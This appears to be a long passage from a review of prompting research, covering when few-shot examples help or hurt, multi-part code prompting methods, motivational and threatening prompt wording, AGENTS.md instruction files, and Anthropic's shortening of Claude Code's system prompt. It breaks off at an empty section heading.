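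In another test, the researchers gave three Qwen2.5 models damaged examples, with half of the tokens replaced by "XXX", the words shuffled or every word replaced. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases, and the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. That seems too strong, at least for Llama. The examples changed 183 of its outcomes but didn't make its answers more accurate overall.

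Some weaker and older models gained from intact examples, even with the corrected scoring. Accuracy rose significantly for Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen-7B, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples. Qwen2.5-1.5B has about a fifth as many parameters as Llama 2 7B, so size alone does not determine which models benefit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models already learned these reasoning methods in training.

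### Copying a less suitable method

An example can make answers worse if it leads a model to abandon a better method of its own. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They used either human-written solutions from GSM8K's training data or the model's own solutions to the same set of training problems, keeping only those with a correct final answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over ten random selections of examples. The two columns with examples show the best result among prompts with 1 to 16 examples.

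| Model | No examples (%) | Human-written examples (%) | Model's own solutions (%) | "Let's think step by step", no examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 74.2 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

Mathstral, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, lost almost 10 points with the human-written examples and almost nothing when its own solutions served as the examples. Both kinds of example showed correct answers to similar problems, so most of the loss probably came from how people had written the solutions. Pushkin and colleagues argue that adapting to an unfamiliar style and format distracts the model from the problem.

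Llama gained 13 points from the human-written examples because, without them, it often gave an answer before working anything out. One problem asked how much water was in a mixture of two drinks. Llama began with "16 liters", reached the correct figure of 15 partway through its explanation, and then continued to a wrong conclusion. The examples showed the working before the answer, but the single sentence "Let's think step by step" worked slightly better.

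The scoring method also affected the results here. One method looked for the marker that GSM8K's own solutions put before the final answer. Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.0% by this method when given a single example and no instructions about format. When the researchers instead asked the model to restate its final answer as a number, it scored 86.9%.

*TEMPER* (2026), a study of emotional wording in mathematics problems, also found that models did worse with standard worked examples. Their accuracy on GSM8K averaged 74.9% with eight examples and 80.9% with a zero-shot prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. *TEMPER* suggests that the simple examples restricted how the models reasoned. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that Ministral-8B copied the simplified reasoning in its examples.

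Examples that show only the answer can stop a model from reasoning. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, models did worse on mathematics and science when the prompt included three examples without working. They probably imitated the answer-only examples and skipped the steps they would otherwise have written. Examples helped most of the models on question answering and summarisation, where the form of the answer matters more.

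Examples can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. In one experiment in the study of compass directions, every example included enough information to determine a direction, but the test questions did not. The model still gave definite directions and scored only 0.21%. Companies that build products on these models face the same risk, and Anthropic has removed examples from its coding agent's prompt.

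### Hard problems with similar solved examples

DeepSeek reported early on that few-shot prompts might harm its reasoning model R1, and evaluated the model without them. One possible explanation was that the standard examples dated from weaker models. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used long, high-quality solutions written by R1 as examples. For each test question, a program picked the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000.

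In tests of five reasoning models, some from the Qwen3 family and others distilled from R1, adding worked examples to the prompt lowered every model's accuracy on both benchmarks, and adding more examples lowered it further. On the 2025 AIME, one example lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On science questions from GPQA, one example lowered it by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 4 to 8. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but accuracy fell in every case.

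The distilled models had learned from R1's solutions in training, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain their losses. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to two other problems. A model may copy steps from a similar-looking question or fail to adapt a useful method to the new question.

One of their cases shows the second problem. The sample problem prohibited certain pairs of adjacent letters, and its solution listed them all. The test question asked how people could choose chairs in a row so that nobody had a neighbour on both sides. This rules out three adjacent occupied chairs but allows two. The model needed to list groups of three, but it assumed that no two people could sit next to each other.

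Their illustration of copying is less convincing. The question was about arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that form a number divisible by 22. The model copied the idea of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to 18. This is true of every valid arrangement, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a mistake and the model may have reached it for a bad reason. Divisibility by 11 requires the sums of alternate digits to be equal or to differ by a multiple of 11. With digits that add up to 36, only equal sums are possible.

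The solutions were also very long, and a control with unrelated text of the same length would show how much of the loss came from length alone. The researchers partly tested the copying explanation by letting the model reason with an example present, then removing the example before the model answered. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but accuracy stayed below the zero-shot level.

Wang and colleagues got better results when they had the model compare the sample problem with the new one, write down which strategies carried over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the sample solution. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the AIME from 34% to 48%. But the method calls the model several times, so much of the gain may come from extra computation. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy from 42.0% to 48.0%, while taking the most common of three zero-shot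 answers gave 46.7%.

### Examples in a simple counting game

Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) found in *Absurd World* that examples could also lower accuracy on a very easy task. A model read a commentary on a penalty shootout with five shots per team and named the winner, or both teams if they drew. One version used ordinary rules. In others, teams scored by missing, the lowest score won, or players shot a net into a ball. Each of 14 models answered 100 questions under each of seven sets of rules without examples, and another 100 with three correct question-and-answer pairs as examples.

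Average accuracy fell from 94.6% without examples to 81.8% with them. Accuracy fell almost as much under the ordinary rules, from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the strange rules cannot be the main cause of the drop.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They drew both the examples and the few-shot test questions from the half of the zero-shot questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, so the few-shot test was harder. But even if every zero-shot error had been in that half, zero-shot accuracy on it would have been about 89%, so harder questions can explain at most about 5 of the 13 points. DeepSeek-R1's results are more evidence that the examples did harm, since it answered all 700 questions correctly without examples but averaged only 92% with them.

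The effect varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-72B did about equally well with and without examples. GPT-4.1 mini improved from 78% to 98% when the lowest score won, the one set of rules it had found difficult. At the other extreme, Gemma 2 27B fell from 48% to 7% when misses scored. Guessing among the three possible results would give about 33%, so the model may have consistently followed a wrong rule or given its answers in a form the scoring program rejected.

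Albright and colleagues do not know why accuracy fell, but suggest that the models were unfamiliar with the layout of the few-shot prompt. The sample answers may instead have made the models less likely to write out the count. Comparing sample answers with and without the count written out would test this.

### When examples shorten overlong reasoning

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached a more favourable conclusion about prompting reasoning models. They tested seven models, five of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding either five worked examples or "Let's think step by step" to the plain question improved accuracy in 72% of comparisons. A single example worked better than several.

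The largest gains came with much shorter reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 10.0% of the problems without examples and 43.3% with them. It stopped to reconsider, with phrases such as "Wait", an average of 414 times per problem without examples and fewer than 3 times with them. On the MATH benchmark, many correct responses with examples had only about 100 tokens of reasoning. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the model imitating the short sample solutions. Such imitation can therefore help a model that would otherwise reason for too long.

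However, the zero-shot scores in this study are suspiciously low. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model solved 6.7% of the 2024 AIME problems without examples, while Wang and colleagues measured 50% for the same model on the 2025 AIME. The two competitions are unlikely to differ enough in difficulty to explain the gap. The models reconsidered hundreds of times per problem, which suggests that they often got stuck repeating themselves. Different generation settings might also have prevented this.

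The distilled 8-billion-parameter model had by far the best zero-shot score on the 2024 AIME, at 36.7%, but its score fell to 23.3% when the prompt included examples. The study is good evidence that a short example can help a model that fails to stop, but weaker evidence that it improves a model that already works properly.

### Gains on code and arithmetic

Examples helped more consistently in *CodeSense* (Roy, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models can predict what real programs do. The tasks included predicting the value a single statement produces and the values of variables after a loop. These were difficult for the 14 models tested. Two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, scored below 30% on single statements in C.

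Accuracy rose as the researchers added examples, and it rose further when they chose relevant ones, such as statements of the same type for a question about a statement, or other loops in the same function for a question about a loop. Roy and colleagues describe the general gains from few-shot prompting as modest. The loop examples may have helped partly by supplying facts, since they included values from the program in question.

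In another experiment, researchers asked models for approximate values, such as a label for a range of numbers, which should be easier to predict than exact ones. When the prompt only defined the labels, the models did no better than on exact values. With three examples, every model did better on the approximate values. The examples apparently showed the models how to apply a definition they could not use on its own, though newer models may not need this help.

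Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, report that worked examples greatly improved a small model's score on one type of problem. They trained the model from scratch, mainly on Tamil text, and gave it 40 reasoning questions with a direct request for an answer, an instruction to think step by step, or three worked examples. With the examples, its score on arithmetic word problems rose from 3 to 11 out of 12.

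The overall score rose only from 14 to 17 out of 40, short of the 6-question gain the team had set in advance as its standard for success. If the 3 correct arithmetic answers came from the direct prompt, the score on the other 28 questions must have fallen from 11 to 6. The team looked at arithmetic separately only after seeing the overall result, so the apparent gain there is promising but unconfirmed. It fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that weak models can learn a method from examples.

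Newer models show a similar pattern on classification tasks. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's results by 1% to 3%, and by almost 4% on detecting sarcasm. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often improved by more than 10%, though it got about 4% worse on one test of sorting questions by type. Sarcasm is partly a matter of judgement, so examples may show what the people who labelled the data counted as sarcastic.

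*FewMMBench* (2026), which tests models on images and text together, reports that instruction-tuned models gained little from examples and sometimes got slightly worse. Models without such training improved much more, in some cases by over 10%. Examples chosen for their similarity to the question worked no better than random ones, unlike in CodeSense.

### When to include an example

A current model can solve the library-cart problem without the baker and bus examples. If a model answers too quickly, asking it to show its working or raising the effort setting is a simpler fix than adding a set of solved problems.

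Examples are more useful when a convention is hard to put into words. A few borderline complaints, shown with a support team's decisions, can convey what that team considers urgent better than a definition can. A small model, or one working with an unfamiliar notation, may also need to see a method applied. In both cases, the model must be able to apply what the examples show to a new question, which becomes harder as the questions require more reasoning.

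The choice of examples affects what the model copies. If some requests lack the information needed to answer them, at least one example should show the right response to such a request. Examples should vary in wording and structure so that the model does not follow one template as if it were a rule. When a task needs reasoning, examples that show only the final answer are risky, and correct solutions written by the model itself may be safer than short ones written by someone else.

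Reading some of the zero-shot responses that the scoring program marked wrong can help explain a gain from examples. If those answers are correct but in the wrong form, a better scoring program or one sentence about the format may be enough.

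## Multi-part prompting methods for code

To get better code from language models, researchers began combining several techniques in one method. A model might write a plan before the code, criticise its own draft, receive a report of the tests its program failed, or act in turn as analyst, programmer and tester. They designed many of these methods around GPT-3.5.

Multi-part prompting methods for code change more than the wording of a prompt. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes between changes to the instructions, changes to the evidence a model sees, and changes to the software around it, such as its tools and checks. Only changes to the instructions are prompt elaboration. A method that makes all three kinds of change can beat a plain prompt even if its wording contributes nothing.

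### How the methods work

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. With a plain prompt, the model writes the function straight away. With a chain-of-thought method, it first writes a plan, such as sorting the list and taking the middle value, and then writes the function from the request and the plan. Self-collaboration divides the work among three copies of the model, which are instructed to act as analyst, coder and tester. In critique prompting, the model looks for errors in its own answer and corrects them.

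A repair loop adds information from outside the model. If the model writes a median function that doesn't sort the list, the function returns 1 for the list 3, 1, 2 instead of 2. Software runs the function, detects the wrong result and sends it back to the model, which tries again. AgentCoder works this way, with one copy of the model designing tests and another writing the program. LDB also records the values of variables as the program runs, so the model can identify where they first become incorrect.

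Repair loops also give the model more attempts. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time and the tests catch every wrong program, three independent attempts with the same prompt will produce a correct program 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of the time. Real gains are smaller because models repeat their mistakes and tests miss some errors, but comparing a repair loop with a single plain attempt still mixes the effect of extra attempts with that of the prompt.

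### Eleven methods on GPT-4o and o1-mini

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, reran 11 published methods on GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They kept each method's original code, replaced the model and averaged three runs. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval's 164 programming problems that each method solved.

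| Method | GPT-4o (%) | o1-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| Chain of thought | 91.5 | 94.1 |
| Self-collaboration | 90.9 | 95.7 |
| AgentCoder | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| LDB | 94.5 | 96.3 |

At 0.6 points per problem, writing a plan first raised GPT-4o's score by about two problems and o1-mini's by less than one. o1-mini received GPT-4o's plans because OpenAI did not allow users to request a chain of thought from it. AgentCoder raised GPT-4o's score by about ten problems, while the best method for o1-mini added only four. Wang and colleagues report that the improvements were generally smaller than in the original studies, though scores above 90% also left little room for improvement.

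The second task was to translate programs between Java and Python. The scores are the percentage of tests that the translated programs passed.

| Method | Java to Python, GPT-4o | Java to Python, o1-mini | Python to Java, GPT-4o | Python to Java, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with no example | 94.7 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| Request with one example | 94.4 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 80.3 |
| Summarise the program, then translate it | 94.1 | 94.3 | 66.0 | 9.9 |
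| UniTrans | 94.9 | 90.8 | 81.7 | 68.2 |
| LostinTransl | 97.1 | 97.8 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Some scores are near zero because the tests expected a single Java function, but the models often wrote a whole class around it. One example was enough to show them the format, so the second row is the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, UniTrans raised GPT-4o's score on translation into Java by 4 points but lowered o1-mini's by 12. UniTrans has the model write its own tests, and when the researchers checked these by hand, some did not match what the original program did.

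LostinTransl did best in three of the four columns, but its repair loop had the unusual advantage of using the benchmark's own test cases, so the model could correct failures that would have lowered its score. A programmer with reliable tests has the same advantage, but the scores do not show how well the method works without them.

The third task was to write a short comment describing a function. A model judge rated the comments from 1 to 5.

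| Method | GPT-4o, Java | GPT-4o, Python | o1-mini, Java | o1-mini, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.14 | 3.71 | 4.23 | 4.12 |
| Four worked examples | 4.19 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.00 |
| Chain of thought | 4.26 | 4.31 | 3.98 | 4.09 |
| Critique | 4.42 | 4.46 | 3.76 | 3.71 |
| Expert role | 4.44 | 4.26 | 3.98 | 4.04 |
| ASAP (examples plus facts extracted from the code) | 4.34 | 4.41 | 4.11 | 4.08 |

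Every method raised GPT-4o's ratings and lowered o1-mini's in both languages. On Python, critique gave GPT-4o its best rating and o1-mini its worst. It is unclear why the models differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra material disrupts o1-mini's own reasoning, but they also note that reasoning models tend to write longer output, which could hurt when the task is to write a short comment. The judge's preferences may explain some of GPT-4o's gains.

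### What the test runs contributed

The methods that improved o1-mini's programs or translations all ran the code and returned the results to the model. To find out how much this feedback mattered, Wang and colleagues removed the test results and repair rounds from each method and kept the rest.

AgentCoder fell from 96.3% to 87.8% on GPT-4o and from 95.1% to 89.6% on o1-mini, scoring below the plain prompt on both models. The reduced versions of Self-collaboration and LDB scored about the same as the plain prompt, between 90.2% and 91.5% on GPT-4o and between 94.1% and 94.4% on o1-mini. LostinTransl also fell, to about the level of a prompt with one example. Assigning roles, dividing the work and writing tests without running them therefore added little or nothing by themselves.

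The gain did not come from the phrasing, but the experiment removed the test results and the extra attempts together, so it does not show how much each contributed. A fuller comparison would also let the model revise its program the same number of times without seeing any results.

Test results can show that a program is too slow, but they do not give the model a faster algorithm. In one HumanEval problem, the model must find the smallest path of a given length through a grid of numbers. GPT-4o's program searched the possible paths and took too long. It still timed out under Self-collaboration and LDB. o1-mini solved the problem with dynamic programming, which stores partial results instead of recomputing them.

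Later work suggests that the software around a model also affects its results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which the same model received the same prompt as a single agent and in a fuller system with several agents. The single agent produced a broken game in 20 minutes at a cost of $9, while the fuller system produced a working one in 6 hours for $200. This is only one case, and the second system spent about 22 times as much, but the prompt cannot explain the difference. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites research on coding agents in which most of the improvement came from tools, memory and other supporting software, and little came from edits to the system prompt.

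### Two small trials on newer models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Ask the AI*, tried planning and self-correction on ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models solved ten problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Difficulty | Plain request | Plan first | Write, then correct |
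|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (2 problems, 6 attempts) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Medium (5 problems, 15 attempts) | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Hard (3 problems, 9 attempts) | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| All | 28 | 29 | 29 |

On the three hard problems, the plain request scored 77.8% and planning scored 100%, a difference of only two solutions. Over all ten problems, the methods differed by one success in 30. The average wait on hard problems was 9.6 seconds with the plain request, 14.5 with planning and 27.8 with self-correction.

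In the other trial, the models wrote programs to draw a Christmas tree. The plain request generally gave the best pictures, while most programs written with the other two methods did not draw a recognisable tree. But the task differed between prompts. The plain prompt was for a "beautiful and festive" tree, and the planning prompt also called for innovation and, if possible, a 3D perspective. The self-correction prompt specified a graphics library and then included a complaint that the star was too far to the left. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, so this complaint may have been false for some trees.

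The two trials had opposite results, and neither separates the effect of the method from that of the task. They illustrate what can happen, but they are far too small to show whether planning or self-correction helps current models write code.

### Pressure, praise and other persuasion

Programmers also add text intended to motivate the model. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of this practice. They wrote eight introductions to a coding request, using tactics from research on how people influence colleagues at work. The introductions included praise, an appeal to friendship, an offer of credit, a reference to official policy and two versions of a threat. The neutral prompt only asked for a solution.

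The researchers tested five open-weight models, four of them based on Meta's Llama, on 1,055 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench. None of the eight introductions significantly increased the share of correct programs. Both threats, which mentioned "very negative consequences", significantly reduced that share and led to more warnings from a program that checks code for security flaws. The effects were small, and the warnings concerned low-severity issues.

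The threats were longer than the neutral request, which was a single sentence, so length could have contributed to the loss of correctness. But some other introductions were about as long as the threats and caused no significant loss, so length is a less likely explanation.

One example in the paper is misleading. It contrasts a program that Llama 3.1 wrote after the neutral request with one it wrote after a threat. The task was to split a text into dictionary words with as few characters left over as possible. Both programs are wrong, although Deaconu and colleagues describe the first as correct. Given the text "abcd" and the words "cd" and "abc", the first program returns 2, but using "abc" leaves only one character over. The evidence for the effect of threats therefore comes from the averages, not this pair.

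On 485 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, the choice of introduction had no significant effect on correctness. Results on this benchmark varied much more between runs, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The models were also weaker than current coding agents and had to write each fix in one response, without running any tests.

### Instruction files in software projects

Developers now put many of their detailed instructions in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents load at the start of each session. A typical file describes the project, lists the commands for building and testing it, and sets out coding conventions. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

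*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. Each agent worked with no file, with a file it had generated using the command its maker recommends, and with the file the project's developers had written.

| Model | Solved with no file (%) | Solved with generated file (%) | Solved with developers' file (%) | Cost per task: none / generated / developers' |
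|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 | $1.15 / $1.33 / $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 | $0.38 / $0.57 / $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 | $0.18 / $0.20 / $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | $0.13 / $0.15 / $0.15 |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points (p = 0.21) and the generated files lowered it by about 2 (p = 0.37). Neither change was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, success fell by an average of only 0.5 points with generated files. The generated files increased costs by 20% on those tasks and by 23% on the others.

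The agents followed instructions in the files. They used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code, which explains much of the added cost. Removing the section on testing from GPT-5.2's generated files cut the cost per task from $0.47 to $0.37 on the lesser-known projects, without significantly changing the success rate. Descriptions of the project did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

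Much of the content in the generated files repeated the projects' other documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted that documentation, the generated files raised success by an average of 2.7 points and did better than the developers' files. An agent can usually read the documentation itself, so a summary helps most when the documentation is missing.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar lack of effect with newer models. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 24 of 45 runs with no file and 25 with the full file. Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 30 of 51 without the file and 29 with it. Letting the agents look up reference pages as needed did no better. But the study had only 17 tasks, which gave it a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

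The individual failures are more informative than the averages. In one task, an agent needed to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure instead. In another, the agent planned the right optimisation but introduced a bug. Khatri examined four such near misses and concluded that the agents lacked skill at the task rather than information about the project. A general guide to a project is unlikely to correct either mistake.

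### Why the cost results disagree

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction files made an agent faster. The researchers had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the file. The file reduced the median time from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. Median total tokens rose by 1.3%, because most of the tokens were input. The researchers did not test whether the code was correct, but they looked at 50 results to check that the agent had made a real attempt.

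Khatri suggests that studies may disagree because they used different agents. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex with a version of GPT-5.2, and its average cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 with the developers' files. The studies also used different tasks and projects, and presumably the files gave the agents different instructions.

In one project in Khatri's study, the AGENTS.md file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per task without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average time fell from 45 to 34 minutes. This result comes from only a few tasks and an analysis that Khatri had not planned in advance, but it is plausible that a warning about a slow command saves work, unlike an instruction to run more checks, which adds work.

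### Choosing what to put in an instruction file

Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, found that including every kind of content they tested in an instruction file did not reliably improve the code agents wrote. They tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, such as a project overview, descriptions of functions and advice on testing. Agents had to rebuild five small Python libraries from the file alone. Only 13% of GPT-5.4's versions passed all the original tests, and none of Gemma 4's did. The most useful content differed between the models. Steps for rebuilding the library produced the most complete successes for GPT-5.4, while descriptions of functions produced the most partial successes for Gemma 4.

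Carefully chosen rules may not help much. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites a study in which randomly selected rules did about as well as rules chosen by people. The only individual rules that improved performance in that study were explicit prohibitions.

An instruction file can still help when it states a choice that the agent could not infer from the code. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents extended a program whose code consistently followed one convention, while the developers wanted new code to follow another. Without guidance, the agents adopted the new convention in none of 60 runs. With a written rule, they adopted it and produced working code in 59 of 60. With only a code example, they did both in 38. In a separate experiment, the rule worked in all 60 runs whether it was in the task description or the instruction file.

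Nearly all the programs passed their tests with or without guidance, so a study that measured only correctness would have found no benefit from the rule. The larger evaluations of instruction files have the same limitation, because they mostly measured whether the code worked and not whether it followed the developers' preferences. A file may be worth keeping to convey those preferences, but developers can leave out general advice that the agent already follows and project summaries that repeat the documentation.

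## How instructions interfere with one another

A system prompt or instruction file can work badly even when each line is sensible by itself. Two rules may contradict each other, or a standing rule may contradict what the user asks for. A long list may contain more rules than the model can reliably follow in one answer. Length alone can also make answers worse, even when the extra text is meaningless.

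### Anthropic's shorter system prompt

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Staff had read records of their own sessions and found single requests containing conflicting instructions, such as one to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. The conflicts were between the system prompt, the user's message and "skills", which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to reason about the contradiction first.

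The old system prompt told Claude to write no comments by default, to keep any comment to one short line, and to create no planning documents unless the user asked. The comment rules were wrong for users who like comments and for complicated code that needs a long comment. The new prompt tells Claude to write code that "reads like the surrounding code" and to match its comment density, naming and idiom. This is less likely to conflict with a project's conventions because it doesn't fix the amount of commenting.

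The new rule depends on the model's judgement. Anthropic says that older models often wrote incorrect comments without the strict version, so it accepted a rule that was sometimes wrong. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic says that older models still receive the full system prompt.

Wu also describes a rule that was too broad. The system prompt used to tell Claude to always verify changes to a program's user interface. This is usually right, but someone who wants a label fixed quickly may not want the agent to start the whole application. An instruction that suits 90% of requests is still in the system prompt for the other 10%. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar adds that prohibitions influence Claude especially strongly and confuse it when the user later asks for the prohibited thing.

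Anthropic also removed examples of how to use Claude's tools, because it found that they confined the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. It now tries to design tools whose use is clear without examples. For instance, the to-do list tool has a status field that accepts only "pending", "in_progress" or "completed", which suggests how to use it. Anthropic has not published a comparison with and without the examples, but its claim fits Pushkin and colleagues' finding that a model can copy a worse method than its own.

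According to Shihipar, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions. Prompts then grew as models became better at understanding them, and are now shrinking again.

### What an unpublished evaluation can show

Anthropic's report deserves some weight because the company can test its own product on far more tasks than most outside researchers can. The report suggests that most of the deleted text did little to help the newest models on the tasks Anthropic measured, but it does not show that the text was harmful or which parts were useless.

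"No measurable loss" also depends on how small a loss the evaluations could detect, and Anthropic gives neither the scores nor the number of tasks. By Miller's formula, a test with a few hundred tasks could easily miss a 2-point loss. The clashing rules were about comments, which tests of whether code works may not measure at all.

Anthropic moved some of the text instead of deleting it. Instructions on code review and verification went into skills that Claude can load when it needs them, and advice on using tools went into the tools' own descriptions. The model therefore has access to more guidance than the system prompt contains.

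OpenAI makes a bolder claim in guidance for GPT-5.6 that Willison quotes, reporting that leaner system prompts raised evaluation scores by roughly 10% to 15% and reduced total tokens by 41% to 66% in a sample of internal coding-agent runs. The quoted passage does not describe the tasks, the prompts or how OpenAI chose the sample. The similar experiences of two competitors offer some reassurance, but outsiders cannot check either result.

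### The 25-word limit

In a case from three months earlier, an internal evaluation missed a problem. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor. Anthropic says this made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. Before releasing the model, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words. Only the limit on final responses had an exception for tasks that needed more detail.

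Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and released the system prompt change with the new model on April 16, 2026. While investigating complaints about quality after the release, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the change on April 20.

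When a company runs many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely, though both were tested on the same tasks. Anthropic does not say how many tasks there were or explain the drop. An agent often uses the text between tool calls to record what it has found and what it will try next, so the limit may have cut out useful notes.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this system prompt, and still tests the effect of individual lines. But when Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change improved the results, Wu said no. The team is adding tests for behaviour that users complain about, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue.

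### A rule-heavy prompt on three models

Anthropic's experience suggests that rules can help one generation of models and hinder the next. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reports such a reversal and calls it the Prompting Inversion. (This study is separate from Khan and colleagues' work on roles.) He gave three OpenAI models arithmetic problems from GSM8K in three forms, including the problem alone and the problem with an instruction to think step by step and state the answer clearly.

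The rule-heavy version, which Khan calls Sculpting, began by telling the model it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine". It then required the model to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, use no outside common sense, show every calculation, and put its answer after "Final Answer:".

| Model | Number of problems | Problem alone (%) | Step by step (%) | Rule-heavy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
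| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

The evidence for the first half of the reversal is weak. GPT-4o solved four more of the 100 problems with the rules than with step-by-step prompting, in one run of each. Even if those four were the only problems whose outcome changed, an exact sign test would give p = 0.125.

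The result for GPT-5 is firmer. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 solved 31 fewer problems with the rule-heavy prompt than with the step-by-step prompt, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But it solved 1,238 problems with the rule-heavy prompt, the same number as when it was given the problems alone.

Scoring complicates both comparisons. Khan's program looked for a number after "Final Answer:", then for a boxed answer, and otherwise took the last number in the response. Only the rule-heavy prompt told the model to write "Final Answer:". Cheng and colleagues found that taking the last number had lowered zero-shot scores on the same benchmark. Part of GPT-4o's apparent gain from the rules may therefore come from answers that were easier for the program to extract. On GPT-5, the rule-heavy prompt had the same advantage but only matched the other prompt's score, so the rules may have done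 some harm that doesn't show in the scores.

Khan's examples show how that could happen. In one problem, Ben's phone was "two times older" than Suzy's one-year-old phone. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 calculated the age of Ben's phone as two years. When the prompt forbade common sense, it added two years to one and got three. In another problem, lemonade cost $2 a cup on Monday and "the same price" on Tuesday, and GPT-5 called the price ambiguous.

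The rules could plausibly have caused these errors, but on the 100 problems Khan examined closely, the rule-heavy prompt produced only three errors, the same number as with no additions to the prompt. Another example, in which the rules supposedly helped GPT-4o, is faulty. The problem lists the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 but describes a pattern that would make the second number 4. GPT-4o answered 17, which correctly continues the listed numbers, but Khan marked it wrong because the described pattern gives 18.

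The study therefore supports dropping rules that a newer model does not need, but it does not show that the reversal is general, because it covers only one kind of problem and one company's models. Its prompt also combines a role, a ban on common sense and a required format. Testing each separately would show which of them mattered.

### Rules that cannot all be followed

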